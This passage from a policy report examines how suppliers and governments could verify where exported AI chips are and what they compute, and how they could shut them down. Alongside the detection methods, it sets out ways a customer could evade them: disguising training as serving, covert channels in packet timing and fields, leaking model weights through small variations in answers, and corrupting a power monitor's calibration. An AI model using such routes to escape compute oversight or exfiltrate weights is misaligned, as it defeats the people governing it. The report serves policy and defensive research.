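The calculation also applies only to the day of the visit. A customer could lend 200 chips to a forbidden user for eleven months and bring them back for an annual inspection, and every sample would pass. The customer couldn't replace the missing chips with chips from another site, because those have different keys, though an inspector who only counted chips would miss the swap. Unannounced visits make it harder to return chips in time, and broken seals may reveal the removal.

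### Government end-use checks

BIS already inspects exported goods through end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examines checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the steps. A specialist in the bureau picks a shipment that looks risky, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer visits the goods' final destination and gathers evidence. The bureau then rates the check favourable or unfavourable, or unverified if the officer couldn't complete it.

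This procedure doesn't meet two conditions of the sampling calculation, because the customer may get notice and the bureau doesn't choose shipments at random. The bureau has good reasons to concentrate on suspicious shipments, but the auditors found that specialists did so inconsistently. One searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavourable and 94 (about one in seven) were unverified, meaning they were inconclusive.

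The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The total covers all controlled products, and the bureau doesn't give a separate figure for AI chips. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which would come to roughly 135 checks each that fiscal year.

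Staff numbers have since risen. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 because its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau has no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

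The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports only 174 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one check for every 10,000. Of 642 checks that the bureau selected over five years, 99 were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff hadn't put a company with an unsatisfactory result on the bureau's watch list. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations.

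### Nvidia's visits

Nvidia also visits customers after delivery, but it hasn't published how many sites it visits, how much notice it gives or how it chooses which chips to inspect. Its dealings with Megaspeed suggest the visits have limits. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang claimed in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs.

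At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren called that claim a lie, citing reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, but doing so did not give its inspectors access to the building.

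An accurate count can also be out of date a month later, so Huang's statement and the reports from Shanghai could both be true.

### Sworn declarations

A declaration is the easiest evidence to obtain, because an executive signs a statement that all the chips are at the approved address and nobody has to enter the site. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that similar documents, such as end-use certificates, are essentially the signer's own claims. A company that intends to divert goods won't admit it in one.

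Swearing to the statement adds a possible penalty for lying. This may deter a large company with executives and assets in the United States, but a shell company abroad has little to lose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests comparing a customer's declared use of the chips with corporate records of its business. That could expose a furniture importer with 2,000 GPUs, but not a real data-centre company that has sold some of its chips.

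### Accredited auditors

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that private firms do the inspections. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, which would also approve the audit plan. Accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could apply for accreditation. The auditors would make random visits, compare the number of servers with the records and inspect a few servers more closely. No such accreditation exists yet, and running the programme would take an estimated 6 to 14 BIS staff.

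The proposal estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Auditors would have to visit sites with more chips more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

That is 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each. That price seems low for a technical inspection that may involve foreign travel, but even at three times the price, the cost would be only 0.015% of the purchase value. The number of visits is a bigger obstacle for the government, since 840 is nearly half the number of end-use checks BIS made for all products in 2025.

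The 95% figure is for the loss of a single chip, so it seems to hold only if every visit to the right site reveals the loss. Checking 150 signatures at a site with 10,000 chips would usually miss one missing chip. A full count of servers might reveal the gap, unless the customer has filled it with a replica.

The companies being inspected would also pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Grunewald's proposal would let BIS penalise a firm that fails to carry out its approved plan. BIS could also reinspect some sites itself, or assign auditors to importers instead of letting importers choose.

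| | Cost | Intrusion | How long diversion could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn declaration | Very low | None at the site | Indefinitely, if the company lies |
| BIS end-use check | Public money; cost per check not published | Officer's visit, usually with notice | Often years, and most shipments never get a check |
| Nvidia's visit | Not published | Visit by the supplier's staff | Unknown, because Nvidia hasn't published a schedule |
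| Accredited auditor (proposed) | About $2.50 per chip a year | Repeated random visits | Under six months in 95% of cases, by the proposal's estimate |

Customers often choose an air gap because their work is secret, so they may mind the intrusion of an inspection more than its cost. A defence ministry might refuse to admit a private auditor or Nvidia's staff at any price but agree to visits by officials of an allied government. The supplier needs to find out whom the customer will admit before it ships the chips, because inspections may be its only way to check on them afterwards.

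## Verifying what the chips were used to compute

Suppose a customer declares that its 1,000 AI chips spent the past year only serving a model, which means answering users' requests with an already trained model. Attestation, location checks and telemetry could give the same results if the customer had trained a large new model or simulated the weather. At the speed and 40% usage assumed earlier, the chips could reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 290 days, so the verifier can't rule out a large training run based on the site's size alone.

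Training and serving leave different traces. A model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training, and it may have billions of them. Serving uses the weights without changing them. In training, the chips also calculate how each weight contributed to the model's errors and then adjust the weights slightly. A large run repeats this adjustment, called the optimiser update, thousands or millions of times. A verifier can look for signs of these updates in the chips' memory, network traffic or power supply.

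### Snapshots of the model's weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep a record of the weights they hold. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip's work, copies the weights to storage that the customer controls, and computes a hash of the copy. It keeps the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a customer who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each snapshot contains only one part of it.

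The customer must also keep a training transcript for every model it trains, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of all the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash of weights on a chip, the customer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier reruns only a few short stretches between saved copies and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. They won't match exactly, because small hardware differences add up.

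The customer with 1,000 chips claims it has no training to document. Shavit suggests verifiers could check served models in a similar way. Since serving doesn't change the weights, snapshots from a chip should match the declared model until the customer switches to another model. If the weights keep changing, the customer has to explain why.

Shavit also calculates how many chips, *s*, an inspector must check in each monitoring period of *M* days:

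*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e<sup>−*fM*</sup>))] × *M*/*T*

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *q* is the share of the customer's chips that the run needs, *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and *T* is the length of the run in days. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot during the period.

A one-year run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs roughly 314 H100s at full speed, so *q* is 0.31 for an owner of 1,000 chips. With a snapshot every ten days on average and 30-day periods, the inspector has to check about seven chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. That figure applies to a run that continues to twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first half doesn't prove that the customer crossed the threshold. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the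 inspector would halve the threshold in the formula and check about 14 chips a year.

The scheme needs firmware that the customer can't replace or roll back to an older version, and that can interrupt the chip and read its memory. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different places.

Honest customers could also have trouble accounting for their chips' work. A weather simulation fills a chip's memory with numbers but has no training transcript, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the verifier's conclusions wouldn't cover them. A customer that deleted the records of a small experiment could also come under suspicion, because the verifier can't tell from one part of a model how large the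 whole run was.

Checking the transcripts is the least developed step. Shavit builds on a method called Proof-of-Learning, but other researchers have fooled it with false transcripts, and Shavit leaves a reliable version to future work. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms.

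### Signed counts and limits on cluster size

A simpler record would be a signed count of the operations each chip performs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a protected meter on the chip that measures activity, such as clock cycles, and signs the result with the chip's secret key. The verifier would add up the counts without seeing the customer's code or data.

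If the 1,000 chips together performed fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, they can't have completed a training run of that size by themselves. But at 40% usage they would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, even if the customer only served a model, so a count above 10<sup>25</sup> wouldn't show whether the chips had been used for training.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, according to Ansari. Their designers intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a customer that cheats. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

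O'Gara and colleagues also propose using such measurements to classify the chips' work. Ansari reports a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using readings such as power, network traffic and processor activity. That result comes from a cooperative setting, and a customer that wanted to hide training could add irrelevant calculations or divide the work among several sites.

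Limiting how the chips connect could make a large training run harder to carry out, because training a leading model requires fast links between many chips. In one design, the manufacturer binds a fixed set of chips into a pod with fast links inside and only slow links to the outside. In another, each chip can communicate with only a limited number of others, and a regulator can adjust the limit. O'Gara and colleagues discuss both designs but leave open how large the pods should be and how customers could securely replace broken chips.

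A customer with 1,000 chips in pods of eight, for example, could serve any model that fits in one pod, but training one model on all 1,000 chips would be much slower. The customer might still get around the limit by sending data through the host computers, tampering with a few chips so that they connect the pods, or using training methods that need less communication. An honest customer whose model is too large for eight chips would have to ask for an exception.

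The size of a job is poor evidence on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a customer can break a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. Traffic within a server may not distinguish training from serving, because both benefit from dividing work among chips. The report suggests controlling the direction of traffic instead. If some chips hold a model's early layers and others its later layers, the network could allow data to move only forwards. This would block training, which also has to send corrections backwards. Serving would need a small exception, because it sends back the text generated so far, which is very little data. The restriction would probably require custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily a customer could defeat it.

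### A checking processor beside each accelerator

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which has two main parts. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors each accelerator and checks whether its work follows an agreed rule. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

In the more robust version, data going to or from the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this by modifying the network card, which a company other than the chip's designer might be able to do.

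For the 1,000 chips, the rule could be that no training run exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The guarantee processors would have to combine their counts, since each would observe only part of a large run. The verifier would receive a signed statement that the customer had kept to the rule, while the model and data stayed inside the enclosure. The agreed parties could later authorise a different rule without replacing the hardware. An honest customer might fail the check by running a new kind of program that the rule wasn't written to handle. The designers want such false alarms to be rare, but no one has measured the rate.

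How soon verifiers could use flexHEG depends on how manufacturers add it:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new accelerators | Best security and access to data | 3.7 to 7.9 years before such chips replace older ones in leading AI development |
| Add it to existing accelerators | Faster, with less help from the chip's designer | Easier for an owner to disconnect |
| Change only the firmware | Needs no new hardware | Relies on the chip's existing security |

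The designers wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, but Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms lack working prototypes. Ansari also rates on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as still needing research.

Ansari notes that there are also no published figures for how much the extra processor would slow the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

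### Network recorders

A verifier can avoid some of these hardware changes by recording the data that the chips exchange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that save random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. The verifier would use the samples and the customer's declarations to check that the chips ran only the declared programs. Taps between servers or racks reveal less than taps inside a server, but they are more practical because the links between chips and memory inside a server would be very difficult to reach.

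The same proposal includes a test for a customer that claims only to serve a model. The taps might be able to confirm that most of the cluster's memory holds particular data, such as the declared model's weights, at a given time. That would leave little memory for training a second model then.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a recorder for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The recorder hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the customer stores the data. The verifier can later require the customer to produce the data matching any hashes it chooses in a secure facility. The declared model is rerun there on the recorded requests, and its answers are compared with the recorded ones. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give the verifier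 a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The customer could try to hide messages in the fields of each data packet that describe its route, or in the packet's timing. The recorder therefore overwrites any of these fields that the customer could choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It gets the random numbers it needs from devices supplied by both sides, so neither side can choose them alone.

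The recorder is meant to stop the customer from sending training results out of the building, but it can't show that no training took place there. Even if the verifier reruns the requests, the customer could still leak data through small variations in the served model's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would need about 460 days, so the recorder works better at a smaller site.

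The customer could also carry the model out on a storage device, so the scheme requires guards or other physical monitoring. An air-gapped site has no outside connection to record, so the verifier would have to place taps between the servers.

Rerunning an honest customer's work doesn't always give identical results, because chips can round numbers differently when they process requests in different groups. The verifier must either tolerate small differences, which gives dishonest customers some room to cheat, or require software that produces exactly repeatable results. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published such software, apparently with little loss of speed.

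So far the design exists only as a simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits per second. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Power sensors

A sensor on the power cable also works outside the chip, and the customer's software can't rewrite its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the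 optimiser update, when the chip waits for memory.

The researchers next tried to disguise training as serving in four ways. In each test, the classifier had examples of the other three disguises but not the one being tested. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. That disguise mixed decoy requests with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of extra weights. Adding a rule that detected the drop in power raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even undetected training would need more chips or more time.

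Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that can be built without examples of training. The verifier records the chip's supply current during the declared work and later flags any readings that look different. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and served a model for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still very uncertain.

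With a sensor on each of the 1,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. The verifier could ignore most of them, because a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a year would occupy hundreds of chips for months. Alarms that continued on many chips at once would be much stronger evidence of such a run.

The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. The two stages of serving a language model, reading the user's prompt and generating the answer, load the chip differently. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recording, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. An honest customer that forgot to declare a workload would therefore trigger constant alarms, although the verifier would notice the mistake.

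Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. In one run where training shared the chip with serving, the monitor then missed all of the training, and it raised no more alarms on the declared work than before. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Ordinary training is not enough for this test, because the compromised monitor still detected it.

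Kimpson's monitor also almost always flagged non-AI work. If the customer ran an undeclared weather simulation, the alarm would correctly indicate that the declaration was false, but it would not show that the customer had trained a model. When Kimpson applied a published classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings, it made a different mistake, labelling every sample of prompt reading as training.

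These results come from single GPUs. Kimpson used a model of only 168 million weights and didn't test customers who adjust their disguise to the detector, or the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. The sensors also need protection from the customer, and Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A single meter for the whole building would be easier to guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for such a meter, but tests it on computer-generated power data because real data wasn't available.

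### How much training could hide in the power readings

A verifier might instead use total energy to estimate how many undeclared operations the chips performed, but the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100s ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values multiplied. A customer can do its declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

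They express the most work that could stay hidden, *β*, as a share of the chips' full capacity for declared work:

*β* = the smaller of *h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>)/*r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *b* and (1 − *h*)*γ*

The first expression is the limit set by energy. The declared work uses a share *h* of the chips' capacity and consumes between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub> of energy per operation, while hidden work consumes at least *r*<sub>hidden</sub>. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chips' idle power. The second expression is the limit set by time, where *γ* is the speed of hidden work relative to declared work.

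For declared work with 16-bit numbers, the measured energy use was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden work with 8-bit integers used at least 0.51 picojoules and ran twice as fast. The value of *b* is about 0.26. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both expressions give about 1.16. The customer could then, in theory, hide more operations than the chips could perform if they did only declared work.

If these shares also held for 1,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the verifier could draw the following conclusions:

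| Evidence | *β* | Hidden operations in 30 days | Time to hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, theoretical maximum | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 100 days |
| Power readings alone, with a schedule the researchers constructed | At least 0.41 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 280 days or less |
| Power readings, reruns of declared work and the strictest other limits | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least 5.4 years |

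The theoretical maximum is probably too pessimistic for training. It assumes that the hidden work multiplies zeros, which takes little energy but is useless, and uses 8-bit integers, which are uncommon in training. With hidden work in 16-bit numbers, the maximum falls to 0.66, or about 175 days. Even so, power readings alone can't rule out the large run. The verifier gets a much better limit by rerunning the declared work under known conditions, which shows how much energy that work should have used.

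### The confidentiality objection

A developer's weights, data and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a company that serves a model also holds its users' messages. Customers may reasonably refuse to show these to a supplier or a foreign government. The designers' usual reply is that the verifier needs only the result of a check:

| Scheme | What the verifier receives | Where the confidential data stays |
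|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes and test results | Customer's storage, and a trusted cluster during tests |
| Signed counts | Number of operations or connected chips | On the chips |
| flexHEG | Whether the customer kept to the rule | Inside the enclosure |
| Network recorder at the site's boundary | Hashes and the results of reruns | Customer's storage, and a secure facility during reruns |
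| Power sensor | Current readings | On the chips, though the readings may reveal some of it |

Customers also need protection from a verifier that takes more information than it should. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so that the customer gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing flexHEG's design so that customers can look for backdoors.

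Power sensors are harder to defend on these grounds. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Their detector worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a slower sensor might still detect training while revealing fewer secrets, though they didn't test how much it would reveal.

The hardest part of schemes that rerun the customer's work may be choosing where to rerun it. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no outside connection, where the customer loads its real data and the verifier sees only whether the tests succeed. Both sides have to trust the cluster's chips, and Shavit expects that keeping the cluster compatible with the customer's hardware could be difficult. A customer that chose an air-gapped site to protect secret work may also refuse to copy that work to a second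 building.

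## Shutdown methods available today

Nvidia says it has no command that could stop its AI chips, even if a supplier caught a customer using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders can't fully check this claim, but Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can only read data from a chip.

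The supplier can still act on the software, services and spare parts that the chips depend on, or ask a court or a government for help.

### Management software and the chip

A program reaches an AI chip through several layers of software. Management software lets staff start, stop and reconfigure machines. The driver, which runs on the host computer, passes calculations to the chip, and the chip's firmware controls the hardware.

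Most remote shutdown methods act on the management software. Without that software, the customer may be unable to set up a new machine, but a chip that has power, a working driver and a program to run usually keeps computing.

| Method | Delay | Needs a connection? | What the customer can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud service | Probably minutes if the rack is online | Yes | Machines already running, if the customer disconnects first |
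| Let a software licence lapse | 20 minutes to 7 days, or up to 3 years with a licence server on site | No, but a server on site delays the effect | Any work that doesn't use the licensed software |
| Withhold updates and security fixes | Months to years | No | All existing software |
| Refuse repair and spare parts | Years | No | Every chip that still works |
| Sue or repossess | Days for an urgent court order, years for a contested case | No | Everything, until the customer obeys or someone removes the chips |
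| Ask a government to act on site | Minutes once officers are inside, often months to get there | No | Nothing on those chips |

### Suspending a cloud service

A cloud operator can remotely stop its racks at a customer site while they are online. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs the management software for its Outposts racks from its own data centres. According to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*, requests to start or stop a virtual machine (a software-based computer that runs on a physical one) fail while a rack is disconnected. AWS's own stop commands presumably can't reach the rack either.

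A customer that expects a suspension can therefore unplug the network cable first. Virtual machines that are already running continue normally, and staff can reach them over the building's own network. The customer can't create new virtual machines, but it can start a new training run on an existing one. AWS states no limit on how long this can continue.

Restarting the machines may not stop them either. Since November 2024, virtual machines on Outposts that use the disks inside the server have been able to recover from a power failure or reboot without a connection, according to AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024). AWS added this function to protect honest customers from outages, but it also makes a suspended rack harder to stop.

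The operator can also lose evidence when the connection fails. An Outposts rack stores its logs and measurements for up to seven days and sends them when the connection returns. After a longer break, some may be missing, according to AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*. However, AWS notifies the account that owns the rack whenever the connection fails, and neither AWS nor the account owner can turn that notice off.

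Google Distributed Cloud, Google's equivalent, has a stricter time limit. When a connected system loses contact, its workloads can keep running for up to seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*. The usual management tools stop working, but the customer can still reach the machines by creating offline credentials. Google automatically opens a support case. It doesn't guarantee support past the seventh day if the fault is outside its control, but the document doesn't describe an automatic shutdown after that point.

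A reboot is more disruptive on Google's racks. By default, a machine that restarts while disconnected can't rejoin its group, because it can't refresh its authentication key without Google. A power cut on the second day offline could therefore stop the work until the connection returns. Customers can allow offline reboots in advance for a period they choose, up to Google Cloud's maximum of seven days.

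Earlier versions were stricter still. Google Cloud managed them from its own data centres by default, and the machines needed a constant connection to operate normally.

Azure Local is Microsoft's software for running its cloud services on a customer's premises. It has to connect to Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). One customer reported on Microsoft's support forum that they couldn't create a virtual machine while the system's connection status was "out of policy". Existing virtual machines appear to keep running.

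Google and Microsoft also offer versions for sites that stay disconnected. Google's version needs no connection to Google or the internet, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, so losing contact doesn't start a countdown. Microsoft says its "disconnected operations" let the customer manage virtual machines, encryption keys and policies on site. The feature was in preview throughout 2025, and an opinion piece in Computer Weekly argues that it still isn't ready for production use.

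| Product | Connected form, after contact ends | Air-gapped form |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Outposts | Running machines continue with no stated limit; logs last up to 7 days | None; the racks depend on a link to AWS |
| Google Distributed Cloud | Work continues for up to 7 days; what happens afterwards is unclear | Runs without contact indefinitely |
| Azure Local | After 30 days, no new virtual machines | Customer manages it on site; unclear whether the 30-day limit applies |

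The three companies wrote these rules for servers in general, and a contract for a large group of AI chips could differ. Google hasn't disclosed whether the TPU systems it sells to customers depend on any similar service.

### Letting a software licence lapse

Nvidia already sells software, vGPU for Compute, that slows down without a valid licence. It lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and each virtual machine requests a licence when it starts. If it doesn't get one, it runs at full speed for 20 minutes and then slows to an idle level, according to Nvidia's *Licensing*. A virtual machine that had a licence but loses contact with the licence server runs at full speed for seven days by default before slowing. In both cases, the virtual machine returns to full speed as soon as it obtains a valid licence.

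Nvidia runs one kind of licence server in its own cloud and could stop issuing licences from it. Customers can instead run a server in their own data centre, with no connection to Nvidia. An administrator downloads a licence file from Nvidia's website, carries it to the server and uploads it. Nvidia says that with current versions, the file is valid for three years from the download. A machine on an air-gapped network can also use a licence file installed directly on it, without a server.

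Nvidia can refuse to issue the next file but can't take back one the customer has already downloaded. A customer that downloaded its file on 1 December 2026 could use it until the end of November 2029, unless the licences it had bought ran out sooner. A customer that runs its own server can also change the seven-day grace period.

Customers can avoid the licence system by not sharing their GPUs, because Nvidia requires it only for vGPU for Compute. Standard programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, need no licence on a server without virtual machines, according to Rafay, a company that sells GPU management software. The same is true when one virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself. A customer whose licences lapse could therefore reinstall its servers without vGPU and keep using its GPUs. Large training runs normally use whole GPUs, so the customer with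 1,000 chips may never have needed a licence.

Nvidia's software for virtual desktops and workstations has a firmer cut-off. Without a licence, CUDA programs slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. But for some uses, Nvidia relies only on the licence agreement to enforce licensing, and its diagnostic tool shows the product as licensed even if the machine has never obtained a licence.

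### Withholding updates and security fixes

When a supplier stops providing updates, the customer's chips and software keep working at first. Nvidia sells security patches, new versions and technical support through Nvidia AI Enterprise, its package of supported AI software. Some H100 cards come with a five-year subscription, which starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, according to Nvidia. A card shipped in January 2023 is covered until about April 2028.

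Nvidia also sells perpetual software licences. An undated Nvidia licence agreement lets customers with these licences keep using the software "at the last-supported level" after support ends.

The effect depends on what the customer wants to do. A customer that keeps serving the same AI model may not need a new driver for years, but one that wants to train new kinds of models will probably need newer software sooner. That customer may still be able to get some of the software, because Nvidia's basic drivers are free, according to an answer on the user forum HPE Community (2025).

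Missing security fixes are more dangerous at a connected site than at an air-gapped one, where attackers have fewer ways in. They can also hurt people outside the dispute, such as a hospital's patients if criminals take over its unpatched servers. A supplier could reduce this risk by withholding only new features and still providing security fixes, but that would put less pressure on the customer.

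### Refusing repair and spare parts

AWS repairs Outposts racks by sending technicians to replace whole parts. They can arrive as soon as two business days after AWS speaks with the customer. If AWS refused to send them, the working parts of the rack would keep running. If a customer disconnects one of Google's connected racks, Google doesn't repair it until it is reconnected.

How quickly this reduces a customer's computing power depends on how often chips fail. If 5% of the remaining chips fail permanently each year, a customer that starts with 1,000 chips still has about 857 after three years and 774 after five. Even at 10% a year, the customer takes more than six years to lose half of them.

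Losing chips at 5% a year is far too slow to stop a training run. It would delay the 290-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations calculated earlier by only about six days, if the customer could redistribute the work without interruption.

Other parts may matter more than the chips. A failed network switch or cooling pump can disable a whole rack, and some replacements may be available only from the original supplier. The customer can prepare by stocking spares and can repair servers with parts from broken ones.

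US export rules forbid companies from servicing a controlled product if they know it was exported illegally. A smuggler therefore can't count on the supplier for repairs, but may find an independent technician who doesn't ask where the servers came from.

### Going to court or repossessing the chips

A court can order a customer to stop using the chips or hand them over, but the chips can keep running until the customer obeys or someone enforces the order. In an urgent case, a US judge may issue a temporary order within days. A full case can take years, and a supplier with a US judgment against a foreign customer usually has to ask a court in the customer's country to enforce it.

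A cloud operator or lessor still owns the chips, so it can ask for them back. US courts can order the return of specific goods before a lawsuit is over, usually if the claimant provides a financial guarantee. A supplier that has sold the chips and received full payment is more likely to get damages than the chips themselves.

The customer may also move the chips before anyone arrives. A thousand H100s fit into 125 eight-GPU servers, which a crew could probably unplug and load onto trucks within a few days. The supplier would then have to find the chips before it could enforce the order.

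Taking back a rack could also destroy evidence. When AWS technicians replace a server in an Outposts rack, they remove and destroy a physical security key, which makes any data left on the server unreadable. This protects customers during ordinary repairs, but if AWS did the same when repossessing a rack, investigators couldn't use that data to find out what the customer had computed.

### Asking a government to act on site

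The government of the country where the chips are located can send officers to shut them down or seize them. Once inside, the officers can cut power to the racks within minutes, even if the site is air-gapped. The customer cannot use the seized chips, but it can continue on other hardware if it has copies of its models and data elsewhere.

Officials could also order the electricity company to disconnect the building. That may not stop the chips immediately, because data centres usually have backup generators with fuel for a day or more. The customer could keep the generators running longer by bringing in more fuel.

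Getting officers into the building can take much longer than switching off the chips. Officers typically need a legal basis and enough evidence for a warrant, and an investigation such as the one into Megaspeed can last for months.

US officers can't enter a data centre in another country on their own authority. They have to ask the local government, which may have no reason to help, since owning chips exported in breach of US rules isn't necessarily a crime there. If the customer is that country's defence ministry, the request will almost certainly fail.

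## Chip licences that expire unless renewed

If the local government won't send officers into a data centre, an outside party needs chips that stop without anyone entering the building. A kill switch can't guarantee this because it depends on a command that the owner can block. Many diverted chips would be shielded, disconnected and in unknown locations, and Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to such chips.

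A chip with an expiring licence stops when the licence runs out, unless the authority, meaning the company or government office that signs the licences, issues a new one. Each licence covers a limited amount of time or work. The authority can stop the chip by refusing the next renewal, without having to find or reach it. An owner who blocks every message from outside also blocks the renewal, so the chip still stops when its current licence runs out.

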